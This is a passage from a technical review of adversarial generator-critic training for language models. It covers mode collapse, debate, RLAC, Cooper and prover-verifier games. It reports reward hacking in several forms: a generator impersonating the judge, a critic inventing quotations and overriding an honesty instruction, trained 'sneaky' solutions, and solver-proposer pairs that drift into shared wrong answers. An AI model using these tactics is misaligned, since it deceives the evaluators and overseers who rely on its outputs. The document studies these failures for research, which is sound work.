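The ideal discriminator score depends on how often an answer is given, but the critic can't tell from a single answer how often the generator gives it. If a teacher tells each of 20 jokes 5% of the time and the generator tells one of them 60% of the time, that joke should score log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, even though it is as funny and as typical of the teacher as the other 19. The critic can learn to give it a low score only by seeing it repeatedly among the generator's answers.

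The generator can lose variety more easily by repeating an answer to one prompt than by giving the same answer to many prompts. In GAD's adversarial phase, each prompt comes up about twice, with eight new student answers and the same teacher answer each time. If a prompt asks for a joke, the critic sees only one teacher joke and can't learn from it how often the teacher would have told others. If the generator gives the same joke whenever anyone asks for one, the critic will soon have seen it hundreds of times and can learn to reject it. If the generator repeats a different joke for each prompt, the critic probably won't detect the repetition. This is an inference from how GAD trains its critic, and Chi and colleagues didn't test it.

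### An algorithm that favours common answers

Policy-gradient training can remove good answers even when the objective rewards them equally. Consider a generator that gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, where A and B are correct and get a reward of 1, and C is wrong and gets 0. To keep the calculation simple, suppose each answer has one adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. The average reward is 0.8, so an update changes each logit in proportion to π(y)·(r(y) − 0.8), where π(y) is the answer's probability and r(y) is its reward. This is +0.12 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for C. A's logit rises three times as much as B's because the generator samples A three times as often. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, B's probability falls slightly even though B is correct.

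If the small updates continue until C is down to 1%, A has about 90% and B about 9%, and the entropy has fallen from 0.95 to 0.35. If A and B had kept their original ratio of three to one, the entropy would have fallen only to 0.61. So over 40% of the loss comes from probability shifting from B, a correct answer, to A.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which the rate at which entropy changes is minus the covariance between log π(y) and the rate at which training changes log π(y). Entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of answers that are already likely, and rises when it mostly raises the probability of rare ones. However, the formula is of limited use for predicting entropy changes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared covariances between probability and advantage with the entropy changes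 in real runs and found generally weak correlations, which it attributes to the theory assuming a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

Training one model in two roles may make its output lose variety faster. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model that proposes coding problems and solves them, while a program checks the results. Entropy fell during training in versions with 3 and 7 billion weights. When they trained the smaller model only as a solver, its entropy stayed higher. They suggest that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights.

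This is modest evidence about adversarial pairs in general. The comparison covers one model size, and leaving out the proposer's updates also means training the model less. The proposer also wasn't strictly frozen, because the solver's updates changed the weights they share. Chae and colleagues also looked at whether the loss of variety reduced the model's ability. The trained model solved more problems than the original when given only a few attempts per problem. The original solved more when given many attempts, as expected if training had concentrated probability on a narrower set of solutions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

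Reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked several versions of a model through training. One version had lost most of its variety in earlier stages, but regained some on most tasks during reinforcement learning. Another, which skipped those stages, kept a median of 94% of the original model's variety. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the starting point, and imitation can reduce variety more than the reinforcement learning that follows it.

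### What the first adversarial text models got wrong

Early work on adversarial text generation largely overlooked this problem. The researchers who introduced SeqGAN trained it on text from a known network and scored its output by its probability under that network, so a generator that repeated one very likely sequence would have scored extremely well. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues exposed this flaw by taking a model trained by plain imitation and lowering its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. On this test, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of its adversarial successors 6.91. The imitation model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 near zero, where it writes almost the same text every time.

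Caccia and colleagues then varied the temperature of each model and plotted quality against variety, using self-BLEU as one of the measures. The imitation model gave the better trade-off throughout, even though their own adversarial model had 300 trials to find good settings and the imitation model had 50. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion using measures that combine quality and variety. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its adversarial model was slightly better on one measure of overall resemblance to real text, although the imitation model's samples appeared more diverse on other measures.

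Today's generators and critics start from pretrained models, so the generator can already write before adversarial training begins. Earlier conclusions about adversarial training may therefore not apply to them, but comparisons that measure only quality are still open to the same objection. Chi and colleagues compared GAD with imitation only at temperature 0.8, using a judge that scored only quality. A lower temperature might have raised the imitation student's score and closed part of the gap, but they didn't test this.

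Researchers now also study mode collapse in reinforcement learning without an adversary. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the same kind of objective that GAD's student minimises, and adds a term to GRPO that matches a target distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so a reward of 1 becomes 2 for an outcome that occurs half the time and 20 for one that occurs 5% of the time. Like an ideal discriminator's score, this reward falls as an answer becomes more common, but it requires no second model.

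### A critic that restored variety in live music

The clearest case of a co-trained critic preserving variety comes from music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer trained to play chords under a live melody without seeing the coming notes. Reinforcement learning with a reward for harmonic coherence led it to repeat a few safe chords. The reward penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a generator can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords.

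Their method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that reads only the chords and estimates the probability D that they come from real music. The generator receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D). For the first 200 generator updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the generator's average reward from it over the last three updates is above 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Like VARL's critic, it stops training until the generator improves. The discriminator trained 40 times during the first 200 generator updates and 27 times during the remaining 800.

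| Training | Harmony | Variety (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| PPO, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| GRPO, no discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 |
| Chords written by people | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is how often the melody note belongs to the chord. The two PPO versions differ only in the discriminator, and the result held across three training runs of each, with average Vendi scores of 25.5 and 20.9. Both versions included a small KL penalty and an entropy bonus, so these alone did not prevent the collapse. The Vendi score is not fully independent, because it relies on embeddings from one of the reward models used in training.

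Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456 and slightly reduced variety. A discriminator that read the melody as well as the chords restored less variety, with a Vendi score of 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that this discriminator memorised particular pairings from the training data.

They also had 12 experienced musicians play with three unlabelled systems: GAPT, the imitation model and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained without a discriminator. GAPT had the highest average rating for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant on the last two. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Besides lacking a discriminator, ReaLchords had less varied training data and no entropy bonus, so the discriminator alone may not explain GAPT's higher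 ratings. The simulated comparison is better evidence of the discriminator's effect.

The repetition here was visible within a single piece, so a critic that reads one piece at a time could recognise it. It would be harder for such a critic to detect that a chatbot gives every user the same well-written story, because that repetition is visible only when stories are compared.

### Does a confused critic prove that variety survived?

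*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports no obvious mode collapse in two language models trained against each other. Argument mining means finding the claims and premises in a text and the relations between them. The generator rewrites each annotated text into three new ones, which are used to train other models. The discriminator must pick the original out of the four texts, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The two models took turns training for three rounds.

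| Dataset | Entropy, rounds 1 to 3 | Critic's accuracy at the start of each round (%) | At the end of each round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 55.0, 63.0, 67.0 | 80.0, 86.2, 88.4 |
| CDCP (public comments) | 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 48.4, 58.1, 66.3 | 81.2, 83.7, 85.6 |
| AAEC (student essays) | 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 50.0, 60.2, 64.3 | 71.5, 90.0, 79.5 |

The critic's accuracy can drop after every generator update even if the generator has collapsed. If the generator settled on a new template in each round, the critic would fail at first and then learn to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues saw such drops and took them as evidence against collapse, reasoning that repetitive output would be easy to spot. But accuracy at the start of each round rose across rounds on all three datasets, so by the same reasoning the output might have been getting more repetitive.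 A simpler explanation is that the critic was improving, but in that case its accuracy doesn't measure variety.

The reward curves don't show whether variety fell, because the reward rises when the critic fails, however similar the generated texts are. The only direct measure of variety in the training log is entropy, which fell by 8% to 15% between the first and third rounds. That rules out a sudden collapse but not a gradual one. The generator's reward also includes a penalty for copying the original text, but this penalty doesn't compare the generated texts with one another. A generator could therefore avoid it by using one template for every original.

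In the published reward equations, all three texts in a set receive the same reward from the critic. If GRPO compares only those three, subtracting the mean reward cancels the critic's contribution, and only the copying penalty affects the generator. Yet the quality of the final data fell when Zhang and colleagues stopped retraining the critic, which suggests that the critic's reward did reach the generator and that the code may group the texts differently.

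The usefulness of the data is better evidence. With only 5% of the original AAEC training texts, adding the generated ones raised an argument-mining model's average score from 45.2 to 53.3, while adding data from a generator trained only by imitation lowered it to 44.0. A severely collapsed generator probably wouldn't have helped that much. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the argument structures and found the generated ones more widely scattered than the originals, but such plots can distort distances and don't show whether variety changed between rounds. Computing self-BLEU and a Vendi score on equal-sized samples from each round would test the claim directly.

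## How do the players exploit the reward instead of improving?

A generator can raise its reward without getting better at the task, even if its output stays varied. When a frozen judge sets both models' rewards, either model can do this by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The most detailed measurements come from the debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used mathematics problems with known answers but kept those answers out of the reward, so they could see when the reward rose but accuracy didn't.

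### Why the truth should win a debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to debate each other. Two models argue in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone, and one model's gain is the other's loss. In theory, the best strategy is to argue for the truth, because a false claim has a flaw somewhere and the opponent gains by showing it to the judge.

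Suppose the generator states the total of 1,024 numbers, which is more than the judge has time to add. The generator must also state the total of each half of the list, and the judge checks that these two add up to the first total. The critic then picks one half to dispute, and the generator splits that half in the same way. After ten splits a single number is left, which the judge looks up in the list. If the first total is wrong, at least one half-total must also be wrong, since two correct ones wouldn't add up to it. A critic that picks a wrong total every time will end at a number that doesn't match the list. If all the generator's totals are correct, the critic can't reach an error whichever halves it picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions.

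Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by checking one side's argument. The same judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger.

The result holds only if the judge decides the last small question correctly and ignores everything else. If a confident tone could make the judge doubt the list, the critic could win without finding an error. The theory also assumes that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes the related assumption that more skilful debaters will lead to more accurate verdicts as long as their skill at refuting grows with their skill at arguing. Kenton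 and colleagues point out that two colluding models could easily fool the judge, so both models must also be trying to win.

Some false arguments may also be too long or tangled for the judge to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions prover-estimator debate, a variant that theorists designed to reduce this risk. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a game of this kind and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

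### A short debate in front of a weaker judge

The DeepMind game is much simpler than the one in the theory. The generator writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic, and the judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Before writing, each player reasons in text that neither the judge nor its opponent can see. The generator's reward is r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's is 1 − r.

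For each training example, the program picks one turn at random, keeps the text before it fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. About half of each batch therefore trains solutions and half critiques. Kenton and colleagues compared this game with two others that have no critic. In the baseline, the generator's reward depends only on the judge's votes. In the other, the generator gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, which gives an approximate upper limit.

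They measured hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The made-up judges below each see 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Generator's reward | Critic's reward | Correlation with the truth | Extra reward for a right answer |
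|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Fooled by the generator | 99% | 90% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Fooled by the critic | 30% | 6% | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The correlation falls whichever player does the fooling, while the rewards move in opposite directions. The last column, the difference between the two acceptance rates, shows the part of the reward that trains the generator to be right. That part has almost disappeared in the second row.

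### What the generator learned without a critic

Before training, the generator solved slightly fewer problems than the judge model, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The three kinds of training then reached these peaks:

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63 | 3 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.74 | 4 |
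| Known answers | 77.30 | 1 |

The judge alone scored 72.63. Using known answers raised the score by 4.67 points to 77.30, and adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points to 74.74. The critic's gain is 45% of the gain from known answers, which is the share of the gap that Kenton and colleagues say debate recovered. Their published intervals imply that the true share could be from about 15% to 75%. That range is too narrow because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent, a limitation they acknowledge. The known-answer score, which serves as the upper limit, also comes from a single run.

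The results after the peak matter more, because Kenton and colleagues found the peaks using the known answers, and a developer who needs a judge has no such answers and can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising as training continued, but accuracy fell and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

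The lone generator learned to add commentary to its solutions, written as if it came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's weights never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These habits raised the reward of wrong answers.

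The same habits worked on problems that the generator had not trained on. The generator did much better on training problems than on validation problems when known answers supplied the reward, but the difference was much smaller when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors may be similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill depends more on the question. A developer can't detect this kind of hacking by checking the judge's scores on held-out prompts, because the exploit raises those scores too.

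Changing the format didn't help. When the judge chose between two of the generator's solutions, the generator hacked it faster than in the baseline. Side-by-side comparison had improved GAD and RARO, but their critics compared the generator's answer with a reference answer and kept learning. A frozen judge that compares two answers from the same generator can reward the more persuasive one even if both are wrong. When the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell rapidly.

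### What the critic learned

Adding a critic gave the judge a second source of misleading text. In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's visible output, its critiques became much longer and the judge, which favours long text, sided with it on almost every prompt, so accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. They think the critic will hack the judge unless training includes some such restriction.

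When a critic wins almost every contest, the generator's reward carries hardly any information, as with the overly strong critics discussed earlier. That would explain a halt in learning, but not the collapse. The collapse may have happened because the remaining differences in reward favored the solutions that best withstood bluster, or because the critic's updates changed the weights that the two roles share.

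Under the word limits, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps that the generator had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it behaved the same way under an alternative prompt that told it to make the strongest case against every solution. With a reward of 1 − r, the critic is rewarded for every rejection, including the rejection of a right answer, so training overrode the instruction to be honest.

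Training also overrode instructions to mislead. When the prompt told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose to about the same peak as before. Ignoring the prompt and solving the problem was apparently the easiest way to get a high reward. This is reassuring about prompts, but a bad habit that earlier training built into the weights could be harder to remove, and Kenton and colleagues didn't test that case.

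In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may make false claims. They want it to argue against every solution as hard as it can, like a lawyer whose duty doesn't depend on the client's guilt. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critiques, so on this view a false critique does no harm if it leads to better solutions. But they describe the critic's capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws as apparent judge hacking, and they worry that the word limit could suppress useful objections as well as exaggeration.

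### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues tested how much depends on the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote. The critic then began to bluff, routinely inventing quotations from the generator's solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

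In a third version of the game, the generator could reply to the critique before the judge decided. With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed most accurate in this version, followed by the version with a critique alone and then the baseline. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. The generator's replies were often as emphatic and accusatory as the critiques, but a reply at least lets the generator point out that a quotation is invented. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding the reply brought no benefit.

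Elasky and colleagues tested how well a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. They trained no models, and scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

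In the successful pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. With only five pairings, this pattern is a hypothesis. Extra replies made no difference here either, but an untrained critic hasn't learned to bluff, so these tests can't show whether replies protect a judge during training.

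A further DeepMind experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and used the known answers to train the critic alone. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise many errors, but had more difficulty convincing the judge of them. The judge may have been too noisy to provide a clear training signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

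### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, at about the same time as DeepMind. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. By contrast, the judge's verdicts in DeepMind's experiment stayed fairly reliable under the word limits.

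Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an easier dataset on which their starting model was already very good at solving problems and judging solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind study, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also used different models, datasets and training algorithms, and the DeepMind critic hacked the judge too until the word limits stopped it.

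The table of made-up judges shows how accuracy can improve while verdicts get worse. The judge fooled by the critic rejects 70% of right answers and 94% of wrong ones, so a right answer still earns 0.24 more on average. An algorithm that compares a generator's answers with each other can learn from that difference. With the judge fooled by the generator, the difference is only 0.09. A critic that attacks everything can therefore leave the generator with a useful signal, as long as its attacks succeed more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

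This supports tolerating a misleading critic, but only where developers can verify that wrong answers still lose more often than right ones. On a task without known answers, they couldn't tell whether a critic that wins most contests was exposing errors or inventing them.

### Did the DeepMind pair settle?

Cycling can occur even when the win rate is steady, so Kenton and colleagues tested each player against versions of its opponent from 5% of the training run earlier and later. Newer generators did better against the same critic during roughly the first 40% of training, and newer critics did better against the same generator during the first 25%. After those periods, neither improved consistently. They saw no clear cycling, and accuracy levelled off at about the time the generator stopped improving.

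Comparing only nearby checkpoints may not distinguish a slow cycle from steady improvement, because in both cases each new version beats the opponent's recent versions. The early gains alone could mean either, although rising accuracy points to progress. The later results are more informative because a continuing cycle would keep producing small gains. In the earlier game with two writing styles, if a cycle took half the training run, a critic from 5% later in the run would guess right about 55% of the time on average instead of 50%. A difference that small is easy to miss without many samples, so tests between distant checkpoints would still be useful.

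To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower than for the generator alone. Smaller steps reduce overshooting, as the calculations on unstable pairs suggest, but they complicate the comparison with the baseline. The lone generator reached a certain level of impersonation 30% of the way through training. If the lower rate slowed everything fourfold, a generator trained in debate would need 120% of the run to reach the same level, so the run would end too early to show it. Only half of each batch trained solutions, which would slow the generator further.

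Delay probably doesn't fully explain the protection. Under debate, accuracy peaked higher and levelled off partway through the run instead of continuing to change slowly. With the weakened judge, the number of debate turns affected how reliable the verdicts remained. But the three baseline runs differed only in their random seed. A baseline at the lower learning rate, trained for four times as many steps, would show how much of the protection comes from the critic.

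It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments, for which Kenton and colleagues give no figures, ready-made frozen critics did no better than the baseline. They conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. This conclusion agrees with GAD, where a frozen critic led to runaway reward hacking. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found little benefit from optimising the critic as well as the generator. That study selected the best of many sampled outputs instead of updating weights, so it could only find strategies that the models already used occasionally. Behaviour such as impersonating the judge in nearly every answer might emerge only with longer training.

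### Paying the critic only for real faults

All of these problems arise because the critic earns its reward by persuading a judge. An alternative is to reward the critic only when an outside check confirms its claim. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one point where the generator's answer is likely to fail, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or a test that a program might not pass. An external validator then checks that point. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Bold type and invented faults earn the critic nothing unless they also mislead the validator.

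This works because an answer is fully correct only if it passes on its weakest point. If the critic always found that point, checking it alone would be as strict as checking everything. RLAC trains both models with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one. For the critic, the better output is the one that names a real fault.

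For eight-sentence biographies, the validator checks facts against Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts from an 8-billion-parameter generator from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The gains in programming were smaller. RLAC raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the results of existing tests raised it to 55.9.

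The authors also tested what the validator and the critic's training contributed, using a 4-billion-weight generator:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

Random verdicts from the validator removed the benefit entirely, so the critic is useful only if the validator is reliable. The frozen critic gave the highest share of correct facts, partly because its generator stated fewer facts. Wu and colleagues consider this gain superficial, but that depends on how much harm an error does. Compared with the frozen critic, the trained critic led to 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones per biography, so it gave the better result unless one wrong fact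 does more harm than about three and a half correct ones do good.

The stronger argument for training the critic is that it found real faults more often than the frozen critic did. Late in training, about 81% of the facts the frozen critic flagged were actually correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. If those rates apply to the biographies in the table, the frozen critic found errors 19% of the time when about 18% of all facts were wrong, so it did little better than picking facts at random. The trained critic found errors about twice as often as random picking would. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

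RLAC can only penalize faults that its validator can check. In a biography, the validator can't check for misleading emphasis or important omissions, so a generator could get worse in these respects while its reward rises.

### Retraining the scorer on checked answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary reward model and uses a rule to retrain it. The rule extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known answer. In a test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct (345 of 360), but it accepted only 63% of all the correct solutions (345 of 549) because many were in a format it couldn't parse. Cooper therefore uses the rule's acceptances but not its rejections. At each step, the generator learns from the reward model's scores for its solutions. The reward model then learns to rank a solution that the rule accepted above a version that an assistant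 model has altered to end in a wrong answer.

One solution in each pair is a rewrite of the other, so the two probably share much of their style and differ mainly in correctness. This makes stylistic shortcuts less useful to the reward model. The reward model is rewarded only for ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, not for giving the generator low scores, so it isn't an adversary.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy (%) |
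|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With a frozen reward model, the Qwen generator lost 16 percentage points, or 29% of its original accuracy. The paper understates this as a "16% relative decrease". The loss may be even larger, because the reported final average is 38.9 but the five benchmark scores behind it average 29.2. The training reward rose sharply to nearly 1 around step 120, while under Cooper it stayed near 0.5. The frozen reward model was good by ordinary standards, with 89% accuracy on a mathematical verification test, but the generator still found answers that the reward model overrated.

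This is strong evidence against freezing a reward model that supplies the whole reward. It doesn't show that a second model was needed, since Cooper beat training with the rule alone by only about half a point with either generator. Cooper's advantage should be greater on tasks where the rule misses more correct answers. Hong and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7% while it and the generator trained together.

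### Training a generator to fool the critic on purpose

A critic usually learns from whatever exploits the generator happens to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made the search deliberate in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained one generator in two roles on school mathematics problems. Both roles rewarded solutions that convinced the critic, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The critic was much smaller than the generator and learned from the known answers which solutions were correct.

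Each round of training began with fresh copies of both models, and only the critic's training data changed between rounds. The critic first trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from all earlier rounds, then stayed frozen while the generator trained against it. This exposed the critic to exploits from every earlier round, but it meant retraining both models each time.

To test the critics, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate generators solely to fool them. Fooling the critic generally took more training steps in later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a critic with a hundredth of the generator's training compute. A critic with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. All the attacks came from models in the same family, so the tests show growing resistance but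 don't establish that the critics are safe.

A critic as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a critic similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Matching the critic's size to the generator's is a reasonable default for stability, but it may make the critic easier to exploit.

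The critics' progress also depended on the exact reward. In one version, a solution of the wrong kind for its role, such as a correct one in the sneaky role, got a fixed low score, and any other solution got the critic's score. Critics trained with this reward didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the critic could tell them apart without learning to recognise errors. A reward that put more weight on being convincing worked better, probably because it made wrong solutions resemble right ones.

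The researchers also tested whether people could check the solutions. The generator trained only for correctness became accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less reliably. The helpful generator became much more accurate than it was before training, and its solutions remained about as easy to judge as the original model's. It was still less accurate than the generator trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

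Adv-RM (2025) and *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (2026) apply a similar idea to reward models by training an adversary to find their weak points. The adversary can find an exploit before the main generator does, but someone or something must still recognise that the highly rated answer is bad. The methods in this section differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

| Method | What the critic produces | What checks it | What the check can miss |
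|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A written critique | A frozen judge | Persuasive falsehoods |
| RLAC | One possible fault | An outside validator | Faults that the validator can't test |
| Cooper | A score | A rule that compares final answers | Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Prover-verifier game | A score | Known answers | Exploits that no generator has yet found |

Debate needs the least outside information, so it can apply to the most tasks, but it gives the critic the most opportunity to mislead. Where part of a task can be checked, the other methods could replace some of the judge's opinion with evidence. In a debate about a research summary, for example, a validator could confirm that the critic's quotations appear in the text before the judge reads the critique. This would have caught the quotations that the DeepMind critic invented, without limiting how much it could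 write.

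## When do the two models come to share the same errors?

A generator and critic can also fail by coming to agree, unlike a critic that bluffs a judge, which still earns its reward by opposing the generator. In co-adaptation, the two models agree more often while the correctness of what they agree on stays the same or falls. This requires no intent or hidden communication, only that each model learns from data the other has influenced and that agreement counts as success.

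The clearest measurements come from pairs in which one model, the proposer, sets questions and the other, the solver, answers them. The proposer also writes its own answer to each question, called a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it. The solver trains on these labels, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver's answers match them. In a generator-critic pair, the critic's score takes the place of the pseudo-label in deciding which answers earn a reward. If the critic learns from answers it has approved, or shares weights with the generator, mistakes can pass back and forth between the two models in the same way. The parallel is weakest for a discriminator or a debating critic, because it loses reward when it sides with the generator.

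### Agreement that outgrows accuracy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this failure co-cheating in *False Frontiers*. They studied Dr. Zero, a method for training search agents (models that look up documents before answering). The proposer reads a source document and writes a question with a label. The solver answers five times. If k of the five answers match the label, the proposer's reward is (5 − k)/4, except that it is zero when none match. One match gives a reward of 1, four give 0.25 and five give 0, which favours questions that the solver can only just answer.

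Suppose the proposer misreads a document and labels a question with the wrong answer. At first the solver almost never gives that answer, so the proposer usually earns nothing. But training rewards the solver for the few answers that match, so the solver makes the mistake more often. When the proposer later repeats the misreading in another question from the same document, one of the solver's five answers matches, and the proposer earns the full reward. The shared mistake then looks the same as a hard question that the solver has just learned to answer.

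Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights for three rounds, each with 18 proposer updates and 25 solver updates. At each of the 129 steps, they saved the document, the label and the solver's five answers. They audited these records after training, so neither model could adapt to the audit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document and judged the saved label and answers against it. It left a case unresolved if the document didn't support a verdict, and it reached a verdict on about 86% of cases from the last round.

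The audit compares each answer with its label. False agreement is the share of pairs in which the two match and are both wrong. Lost credit is the share in which the answer is right but the label is wrong. It follows that

agreement = correct answers − lost credit + false agreement

For the 4-billion-weight model in the third round, accuracy minus lost credit plus false agreement gives an agreement rate of 66.9% − 2.0% + 6.1% = 71.0%. Ordinary label noise mostly adds to lost credit, which makes agreement understate the solver's accuracy, while false agreement makes it overstate that accuracy. In the first round, false agreement was only 0.4% for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger one, and wrong labels more often caused lost credit. By the third round, false agreement had reached 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit had fallen. About 12% of the matches that the larger model's loop counted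 as successes were shared mistakes. Harder questions could have lowered accuracy, but they wouldn't explain why both models increasingly gave the same wrong answer.

The solver's average score on seven outside question-answering benchmarks nevertheless rose, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the smaller model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the larger one. A developer watching only those scores would have seen slow progress and no sign of a fault.

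### Checking again or checking independently

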